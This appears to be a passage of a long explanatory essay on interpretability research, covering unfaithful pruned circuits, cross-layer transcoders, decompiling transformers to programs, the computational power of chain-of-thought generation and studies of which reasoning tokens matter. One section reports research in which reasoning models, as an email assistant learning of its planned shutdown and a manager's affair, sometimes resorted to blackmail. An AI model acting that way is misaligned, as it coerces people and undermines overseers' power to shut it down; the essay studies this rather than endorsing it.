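In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. On two of the tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

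Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The original task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name was a girl's. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" for boys' names and "when" for girls' names. No sensible model of English does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers a probability above 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning shouldn't have found any circuit for the nonsense task.

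Pruning can produce such a circuit because it removes nodes selectively, so it can keep one of two canceling contributions and drop the other. A comment on Drori's post describes similar effects in pruned graphs from parameter decomposition and recommends that field's remedy, which is to let an adversary decide which of the rejected nodes to restore.

Pruning also changed what the surviving parts did. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly to the name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned model, it attended equally to all tokens, which still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names. One node was positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names after pruning. Another detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

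The most serious failure concerned new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so two rules fit equally well:

| Rule | "leo … mia urged" | "leo … alex urged" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the gender of the first name | him | him |
| Use the opposite gender of the second name | him | her |

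The full model was right in 89% of sentences where the two names had opposite genders and 81% of those where they had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well enough on the pruning task. Many of these circuits followed only the second rule and failed when both names had the same gender, so an analyst who fully understood one of them would still be wrong about how the model works.

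Layer normalization contributed to the problem. It scales up whatever is left after a removal, as it does when researchers remove a single attention head, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. This change improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have been more faithful, although they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that replacing nodes with their averages is not a complete test of faithfulness.

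Drori criticizes pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. But the figure of 16 depends on pruning. Gao and colleagues used the same pruning method on both kinds of model, so its flaws may not explain the whole difference. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compared sparse and dense models without extracting circuits. They removed a single weight from an otherwise intact model and recorded where the model's predictions changed. This avoids the main problem with pruning, because removing one weight can't create a new circuit out of hundreds of canceling parts.

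A language model then looked at the most affected passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions that might describe them. For example, one weight mattered when the current token was "import" or "from". To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function returned true, and then removed it only where the function returned true.

Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it. If restoring the weight only at the described positions brings the loss to 2.0001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions brings the loss to 2.0008, those positions recover 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A description passes if it scores at least 75% and covers no more than half of all positions, so the description "always" can't pass.

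The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed robustly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For the last column, they scored each description on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average. The first column shows why this was necessary, since even in Pythia-70m, a small language model trained on many kinds of text, 12% of weights initially seemed to have a good description, but almost none of those descriptions passed this test.

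Drori's two models allow the fairest comparison, because they were trained on the same stories. But Drori's sparse models are also at least eight times as wide as the dense one, so density isn't the only difference. The percentages also vary with the language model that writes the descriptions, by up to 30 percentage points on the less strict measures. But the four models being compared ranked in the same order with each of the four language models the researchers tried.

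This is better evidence that density matters than the circuit sizes are, but most nonzero weights have no reliable description, in the sparse models too. The functions depend only on nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an unfinished string". Even with a good description, an analyst knows when a weight matters but not necessarily what it computes.

Sparse activations can also make neurons easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), a small transformer with only 8 active neurons per layer scored 0.866 on a test of how well short descriptions predict neuron activity. An equally accurate dense model scored 0.605, and guessing would score 0.5.

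### When a sparse substitute skips a step

Transcoders, unlike sparse training, leave the model itself dense. A cross-layer transcoder is a single sparse substitute for all the MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to that layer and every later one.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tested whether such a substitute preserves the steps of the original calculation. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that they knew the correct answer. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*:

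*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1),  *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1),
*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1),  *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1),
*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1).

The first layer computes *e* through *h*, and the second computes *i*. When *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum in the last line is 1 and *i* is 0.

The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers for all 16 inputs, but with enough pressure toward sparsity, it used no features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote the final result directly, replacing a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A transcoder trained separately for each layer can't do this, because its first-layer features can't write the second layer's output.

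According to a longer version of the study, posted on LessWrong, training encourages the shortcut because the sparsity penalty depends mainly on how many features are active. Once a feature is active in the first layer, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. Nothing in the penalty favors keeping the intermediate steps.

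The researchers found signs of the same problem in language models. In GPT-2 Small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, the first two layers accounted for nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the predicted token, while the contributions of separate transcoders accumulated steadily from layer to layer. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

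In an earlier example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, two neurons can compute absolute values exactly as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), but a transcoder can still learn a different mechanism.

### Turning a transformer back into a program

Writing down a network's program is the most direct way to show that the network is readable. RASP, the small language modeled on the transformer, makes this possible in principle. In 2023, Lindner and others presented Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Several researchers then recovered programs from transformers that Tracr had built, but these results did not show whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

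In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first translate the network into a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace layer normalization. They then remove lines that hardly affect the output and replace matrices and MLPs with simple named operations where possible. They count a program as a success if it matches the network's answer at every relevant position for at least 90% of inputs.

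The first translation can be enormous. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the researchers trained two networks with four heads per layer:

| Network | Lines after translation | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 56 | 3 |
| Four layers | 16,201,616 | 3 |

The three-line program computes each character's share of the text and outputs the character with the largest share. Neither it nor the 16-million-line version contains a loop or a branch, but a person can read only the three-line version.

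Another network learned to copy strings in which no character occurs twice. In simplified form, its program is:

```
previous = the token just before this position
answer = the token whose "previous" equals the current token
output answer
```

This is the induction head that Elhage and colleagues found by hand, but the extraction method found it automatically.

A third program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Like the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, it averages over the text, but it also tracks the share taken up by the marker at the start. With *o* opening brackets, *c* closing brackets and one start marker in *n* tokens, it allows another opening bracket if

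*o*/*n* − *c*/*n* < 4/*n*.

The length *n* cancels out, so a longer text doesn't dilute the count.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Extraction mostly worked when a network could also handle the longer inputs:

| Type of task | Could handle longer inputs | Programs extracted from these | Could not handle longer inputs | Programs extracted from these |
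|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Each count is a number of tasks. For brackets nested up to three deep, extraction failed because a linear function could not replace layer normalization. When the researchers required a match only on short inputs, they could extract programs from some of the other networks but not all, even though those networks performed well at these lengths.

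Extraction also relies on pruning, so Drori's concerns are relevant. But the objective in extraction is to match the network's own output, including its mistakes, whereas in Drori's experiments it was only to get the correct answer to a task. Extraction must also match the output on inputs of many lengths, which excludes some shortcuts. Matching outputs still doesn't prove that the network goes through the same intermediate steps as the program.

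All the networks in these experiments were small transformers without branches, but extraction produced a short program for only some of them. The difference must therefore come from what the networks learned, not from their architecture. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is too varied. But they think language models may contain short programs for particular skills, as induction heads suggest.

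## Text generation as a loop around the forward pass

A forward pass produces scores for a single next token. To write a whole answer, a separate program has to run the pass repeatedly, which researchers call autoregressive generation:

```
text = prompt
repeat:
    scores = forward_pass(text)
    token = choose(scores)
    text = text + token
    if token == END: stop
```

The `choose` step either takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, with probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. `END` is a special token that marks the end of an answer. Most systems also stop at a maximum length.

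This program has a real loop. After each pass, it jumps back to the start of the loop unless the new token is `END`, and that token depends on the data. Its control-flow graph has four nodes: the first line, the three lines that extend the text, the test, and the exit. Premise 1 is therefore true of a single forward pass but not of generating a whole answer.

### What the loop remembers

In the code above, only the text carries over from one round to the next. Real systems also store the attention heads' keys and values to avoid recomputing them. For GPT-3, this key-value cache holds 96 × 96 × 256, or about 2.4 million, numbers for each token.

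The cache contains only values that the system could recompute from the tokens. In a standard decoder, the type of transformer described so far, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end doesn't change anything the model has already computed. The weights and tokens therefore determine the complete state of the computation. Random sampling affects later passes only through the tokens it selects.

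The cache also can't carry a result back to an earlier layer. A head in layer 40 reads what the first 39 layers computed at earlier positions, but no head in layer 1 can read the output of layer 96. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer text makes the computation wider but not deeper, and the model gains depth only when it produces a token and receives it as input. That token can carry much less information than the residual stream, which has 12,288 entries at the end of a pass. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

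### Parity, one bit at a time

Even one bit per pass can make a large difference. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. An ordinary program computes it with a loop and a branch:

```
state = 0
for each bit in the input:
    if bit == 1: state = 1 - state
```

For the input 1011, the states after successive bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1. A transformer can run this loop by writing each state as a token, so that each pass only has to combine the last written state with the next input bit. An input of 1,000 bits takes 1,000 passes, each using the result of the one before. The number of sequential passes therefore grows with the length of the input, although the depth of the network stays the same.

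Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on this task and found how they do it. Suppose the four bits are at positions 1 to 4, a marker for the end of the input is at position 5, and the model has written two states, at positions 6 and 7. To write the third state:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
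2. The first MLP computes which bit comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and copies the bit there.
4. The second MLP combines this bit with the last written state, which is already in the residual stream.

For inputs of the same length, the attention heads attended to nearly the same positions regardless of the bits' values. The heads carry out the loop, and the second MLP computes the update. Cabannes and colleagues confirmed this division by training a model to copy bits and then retraining only its second MLP on parity, which was enough to reach 100% accuracy.

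A computation of fixed depth can also find the parity without writing anything. Let *T*ₖ be 1 if at least *k* of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For four bits, the parity is

*T*₁ − *T*₂ + *T*₃ − *T*₄.

For 1011, which contains three 1s, this is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. All four tests can run at the same time, and longer inputs only require more tests.

In practice, transformers rarely learn to do this for long inputs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) links this difficulty to how changing any single bit changes the answer. Earlier research found that a transformer can represent such a function only with finely tuned weights, where small changes greatly increase the loss, and that writing out intermediate steps makes the loss much less sensitive to those changes.

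Amiri and colleagues also proved that an idealized transformer whose heads each attend to exactly one position needs a number of written steps proportional to the input length to compute parity. When they trained real transformers on inputs of up to 500 bits to skip steps by writing only every *k*th state, the models succeeded up to a *k* of about 3.

### What one pass can't compute

Complexity theorists study fixed-depth computation with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. (These are not the circuits of interpretability research.) A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if there is a circuit for every input length that solves it, and

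- the depth is the same for all lengths,
- the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, and
- the gates compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, with any number of inputs.

A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With some inputs fixed at 0 or 1, it can test whether at least *k* of the others are 1, so parity is in TC⁰.

A transformer that answers after one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to earlier proofs that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The proofs assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the network's numbers have on the order of log *n* bits for an input of length *n*. If the precision doesn't grow with *n*, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that lacks MAJORITY gates and doesn't include parity, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024)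 showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

Tracking rearrangements is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each input token names a way to rearrange them. The task is to give the final order of the cups. This depends on the sequence of the rearrangements, not just on how often each one occurs. With three cups ABC, for example, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Most researchers believe that no TC⁰ circuits can do this task for five cups, though nobody has proved it.

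He and colleagues trained small transformers on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They first had models compute the result of each initial stretch of the input in a single pass, with the correct result supplied for every stretch during training:

| Layers | Rearrangements that one pass could track |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

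A model that wrote the current arrangement after every step needed only four layers to answer correctly at all tested lengths, up to 128. When the researchers replaced its written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 possibilities (1.7%). Models that wrote only some of the intermediate arrangements also did no better than guessing.

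The TC⁰ limit concerns what happens as inputs grow, so it doesn't rule out solving any particular short problem. In these results, eight layers were enough for about 110 rearrangements, and large language models have many more layers.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | Problems the transformer can solve |
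|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | All problems that a finite-state machine can solve, but none that need memory beyond about *n* |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n* |

A finite-state machine reads the input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The programs for parity and the cups are examples. Finite-state machines can solve some problems believed to be outside TC⁰, so writing a number of tokens proportional to the input's length probably does let a transformer solve more problems. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which log *n* tokens help.

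A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating one token for each step of the machine. When the machine returns to a cell of its tape, an attention head finds the most recent step that wrote there. The construction requires a slightly more flexible layer normalization than usual and heads that spread their attention equally over some positions and ignore the rest.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can evaluate any Boolean circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, even with fixed precision. The model can write the value of one gate per token and look up earlier values to compute later gates. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that transformers of constant size can solve two basic mathematical tasks by writing out the derivation in ordinary notation. All these proofs show that suitable weights exist,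 but not that training will find them.

Simulating a Turing machine is also slow, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach a distant cell. Textbook algorithms assume a computer that can read any memory cell in one step. Ignoring constant factors, sorting a million items takes around 20 million steps on such a computer and tens of billions on a Turing machine with one tape. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that doesn't simulate a Turing machine. It runs *t* steps of an ordinary algorithm using on the order of *t* log²(*n* + *t*) tokens, or *t* log(*n* + *t*) if the algorithm doesn't multiply or divide.

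In this construction, the model writes a log of changes to memory. For a debt of 250, the debt program from the first section would produce records such as debt = 150, months = 1, debt = 50, months = 2. To read a variable, the model attends to the latest record for its address. One address holds the program counter, the number of the next instruction, so even the original program's jumps appear in the text. Longer computations need a slightly wider network. The construction also has fixed-width versions, but these either contain a recurrent layer or feed a vector back into the model instead of a token.

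Looping over layers can replace some written tokens. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine and runs its block of layers *L* times per token. It writes one token for every *L* tokens the same simulation would write without the inner loop, and needs a context *L* times shorter. With *L* = 10, for example, it writes 100 tokens instead of 1,000 and leaves out the nine states between one token and the next.

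The number of tokens in a text therefore doesn't always show how many sequential steps the model carried out. Zhou and Lu assume that the cache starts with the right values, without showing that the model could compute them from a prompt. With such a cache, the weights and tokens alone don't determine the state. Zhou and Lu report no experiments, and suspect that such a model would be hard to train because the text wouldn't contain the skipped states.

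### Running any program

The generation loop can run any program if the length of the text is unlimited. Pérez and others proved this for an idealized transformer in 2021. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed it for an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001.

They used Lag systems, a simple kind of computer described in 1963. A Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, looks up the rule for them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. For instance, if every rule outputs a copy of the first symbol, the string abc becomes bca and then cab. Moving the string like this lets the system read all of its memory.

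Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules that read two symbols each. They then found a prompt with which the model, using greedy decoding, applied every rule correctly. Running a Lag system consists only of applying its rules, so 2,027 tests were enough to prove that the model can run any program.

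The proof requires an unusual form of generation. At each step, the model receives its instructions and a short window that moves forward from the beginning of a long string, and its output is added to the end of that string. The model must also sometimes write two symbols in one step, because otherwise the string could never grow and the memory would be limited to the length of the input.

This ability depends little on the network. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the test successfully with Meta's Llama 4. They then replaced Llama 4 with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained two additional networks to translate the symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, the random networks also applied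 every rule correctly.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes language models easier to program but isn't what makes them universal. The network in these proofs serves as a lookup table with fewer than 2,000 entries, and the loop and unlimited memory provide everything else that universality requires. We can therefore infer almost nothing from universality about what a particular model has learned or how it normally writes an answer.

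### Whether generation ever stops

If the generation loop can run any program, no method can decide for every prompt whether the model will ever produce the end token. Someone could write any program into the prompt and use such a method to decide whether the program ends, which is impossible to do for all programs. The same limit applies to loops in ordinary code, and here it requires text that can grow without bound.

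A maximum length, such as GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, guarantees that generation ends. A compiler could then unroll the loop, as with the debt program, into straight-line code with 2,048 × 192 = 393,216 successive stages.

Some systems instead drop the oldest token when the context is full and keep generating. With greedy decoding, the next token then depends only on the last 2,048 tokens, and there are about 10⁹⁶²³ possible windows of that length. If a window occurs twice, the model will repeat the same text forever. Running the model until it produces `END` or repeats a window would therefore show whether it stops, but this could take far too long to be useful. The same is true of ordinary computers, whose memory is also finite, and programmers still have to reason about their loops.

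With random sampling, generation ends with probability 1 unless the system excludes unlikely tokens, although it may take an extremely long time. This is because softmax gives every token, including `END`, a positive probability, and there are only finitely many windows.

### Control flow with a single jump

A program that repeats the same instructions until a single test ends the loop can do everything that a program with many branches can. Text generation has this structure, since its only jump leads back to the start and its only test is for the end token.

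*mov is Turing-complete* (Dolan, 2013) shows that a fixed list of `mov` instructions, followed by one jump back to the start, can simulate any Turing machine. `mov` is an instruction of the x86 processors found in many personal computers. It copies a value between memory and the processor, or puts a fixed value in either, but it can't compare numbers or jump.

The program compares two addresses, A and B, by using them:

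```
mov [A], 0
mov [B], 1
mov R, [A]
```

The first two lines store 0 at address A and 1 at address B, and the last line loads the value at A into R. If A and B are the same address, the 1 overwrites the 0 and R becomes 1. Otherwise, R becomes 0. To choose between two values, the program stores them at neighboring addresses, N and N + 1, and loads the one at N + R. This has the same effect as the select instruction in if-conversion.

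In every round, the program checks one rule in the Turing machine's table. If the rule doesn't apply, the remaining instructions still run but leave the tape unchanged. When no rule is left to check, the program loads a value from an invalid address, which makes the processor abort the program.

The control-flow graph of this program is a single block that loops back to its own start, whichever Turing machine it simulates. The machine's states and transitions are stored in memory as data. Attention can make similar choices in a transformer by selecting which positions to copy from. The lack of branches in the forward pass therefore does not limit the control flow that generation can carry out.

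### The interpreter and the program it runs

Binary analysts face the same problem with interpreters, which are programs that read another program as data and run it. Some software makers and many malware authors use interpreters to hide what their code does. A tool translates the original program into an invented instruction set and packages the result, a list of numbers, with an interpreter that runs it.

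Kinder, in *Towards Static Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Binaries* (2012), works through a short example with two variables, x and y:

| Numbers in the hidden program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 52, 1, 2 | Set y to 10 |
| 3, 1 | Add 1 to y |
| 3, 1 | Add 1 to y |
| 8, 0, 3 | If x is 0 or less, skip the next instruction |
| 3, 1 | Add 1 to y |
| 18, 1 | Pass y to an external function |
| 0 | Stop |

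A standard analysis records the range of possible values of each variable at each place in the program. In the original code, it quickly finds that the function receives 12 or 13. The interpreter's control-flow graph, however, is a loop with one case for each type of instruction, and it would be the same for any other hidden program. All three additions run through the same few lines of the interpreter, so the analysis merges their ranges. Soon it can no longer determine where the instructions begin or give useful limits for y.

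The remedy is to find the virtual program counter, the variable that tracks the interpreter's position in the hidden program. Kinder's analysis records a separate set of ranges for each value of this counter, which makes it as precise as an analysis of the original code. But finding the counter can take manual work.

A transformer can also be an interpreter. Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, set the weights of an eight-layer looped transformer by hand so that each pass executes one instruction of a program compiled from C. The first layer fetches the instruction at the program counter, the fourth subtracts, and the seventh chooses between the next instruction and the target of a jump. The same weights can play Snake with a program of 210 instructions or solve Sudoku with one of 284. Someone who understood every weight would still not know which program the network was running, because the program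 is in the data it carries from one pass to the next. However, Loom carries over a table of about 159,000 numbers, while a language model carries over one new token.

In the parity models of Cabannes and colleagues, the distance from the end marker serves as a virtual program counter. An analyst can sort the passes by this distance and describe each one exactly. At step 3, for example, the model reads bit 3 and updates the state. For a language model writing an answer in English, it is much less clear what the counter would be. Its weights contain facts and skills as well as any general ability to follow instructions, so the hidden program would be partly in the weights and partly in the text.

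## Whether the written tokens show the control flow

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer a difficult question. The text can look like a record of control flow. After "Wait", for example, a model may return to an earlier step and check it, as if the word were a jump instruction. If such words determine what happens next, an analyst could follow the control flow by reading the text, without examining the network's internals.

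The text could relate to the model's decisions in several ways, each of which needs different evidence:

| Possibility | What an experiment has to show |
|---|---|
| The written token decides what follows | The earlier text stays fixed, another likely token replaces the written one, and the outcome changes |
| An earlier forward pass has already decided | Activations from before the token predict the later text, and changing them changes that text |
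| The text leaves out what decided | Changing part of the prompt changes the answer, but the text never mentions that part |

More than one row can apply to the same answer. For example, a forward pass may almost determine the next word, and that word may then influence every later pass.

### Replacing single tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for forking tokens, where picking a different likely token greatly changes how the text ends. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven tasks. At every token of an answer, they took the alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. Analyzing one answer used about a million tokens.

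In one question, the model first had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The model then wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Continuations from "Robin" gave completely different answers. Some tokens that look trivial also changed the likely answer. In an arithmetic problem, it depended on whether an opening parenthesis or the word "by" came next.

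The researchers used a statistical test to find answers with at least one abrupt change in the likely outcome:

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Writing a short story with one of two endings | 7% |
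| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |

Some of these changes occur when the model writes the answer itself, and are not forks in the reasoning. In one physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the first digit of its answer. It gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%.

Those probabilities also help show whether the forward pass or the sampling determines the token. At 54% against 29%, either token could easily be written, and under random sampling the draw determines which one is. If the pass had given the 9 a probability of 99.9%, the pass itself would have determined the token, and replacing it would show only how that choice reaches later passes.

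Unlikely forks add up over a long text. If 20 tokens each have a 5% chance of sending the text in a different direction, the chance of avoiding all 20 forks is 36%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of getting through a whole answer without a major change in the likely outcome. The averages for their seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%. Even the coin task, where no answer had an abrupt change, averaged only 20%, because the estimate also counts forks that the model passed without taking.

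*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes similar forks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The researchers weakened a direction in the activations that favors common tokens. In one word problem, the original model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the birthday host. The altered model instead wrote "invited", which was already among the original model's top three choices, and then included the host and reached the right answer. However, the alteration stayed in place for the rest of the text, so the two runs differ in more than one token, and the paper offers its three examples only as illustrations.

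*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) reports that, in two small models, the first word of a reasoning step also tends to match the kind of reasoning that follows. The word could determine the kind of reasoning, or the kind of reasoning could already be set before the model writes the word. Distinguishing these explanations requires replacing the word and checking whether the reasoning changes.

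### Replacing whole sentences

A reasoning text can run to thousands of tokens, most of which only affect the wording, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied sentences instead in *Thought Anchors*. They used a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect text, which averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated the rest of the text 100 times starting just after it and 100 times starting just before it. From the second set, they kept only the runs whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original.

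A sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers. Suppose 80% of runs give the right answer with the sentence, but only 40% do with a different one. The importance is then

0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt were more important on average than those that recall facts or calculate.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first wrote that each of the five base-16 digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to 419,430 and then to the correct answer, 19. The answer is 19 and not 20 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13.

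An older method, forced answering, cuts the text off after a sentence and makes the model answer at once. It misses the importance of sentence 13, because a plan doesn't help a model that can't write out the steps that follow from it. Calculations look most important instead. In a program, the plan would correspond to the branch that selects a method, and the calculations to the instructions that compute the result.

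A model may also write the same idea a few sentences after researchers remove it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the text. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers took 20 such texts from each model and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

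Sentences about the model's own survival looked like the motive, but they disappeared after one to four removals. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, about the same as raising a 50% chance to 52–54%. Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, mattered more. A sentence that reads like the condition of a branch may therefore have almost no effect on which branch the model takes.

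The replacement sentence has to be one the model could have written at that point. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubts or alternatives, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences of the same kinds had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them in that context, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. Earlier experiments with handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much the text matters.

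### How later passes read the text

In the parity models of Cabannes and colleagues, the written bits are the complete state of the loop, and two attention heads retrieve the information used at each step. When the researchers blocked attention to the end marker or to the current input bit, accuracy fell almost to chance. When they blocked all other attention, accuracy stayed perfect. Training sometimes produced other solutions, even for this simple task. In some small models, the second head attended only to every other position, probably because the first head had already combined neighboring bits at those positions.

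Reasoning texts don't have such a regular layout, so a head can't find the relevant sentence by counting positions. Bogdan and colleagues found heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The 16 most concentrated heads mostly attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads. They attended more to plans, doubts and checks than to calculations. Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But attention also depends on a sentence's position in the text, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of position from that of importance.

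To trace individual links between sentences, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. In the base-16 problem, the decision to recheck the answer of 20 affected a later sentence stating that this conflicted with 19, which in turn affected the attempt to resolve the conflict. The link strengths correlated only weakly with those from resampling, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of this gap is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

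*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that three models could still extract answers from reasoning text after it was shuffled and much of it was removed. In mathematics, the models needed only the numbers and symbols, which included the answer itself where the text stated it. But finding an answer in a finished text is much easier than producing the text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could have written the steps in any order.

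### Planning a word before writing it

Given a first line ending in "grab it", Anthropic's model Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, Lindsey and others found that features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This suggests that the control flow of the second line depends on a choice that appears in the text only at the end.

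Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require two causal effects to establish planning. The internal representation of the planned word must make the model write that word later, and it must also make the model choose earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to predict a later word from activations isn't enough, because a model that always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead but needs no plan.

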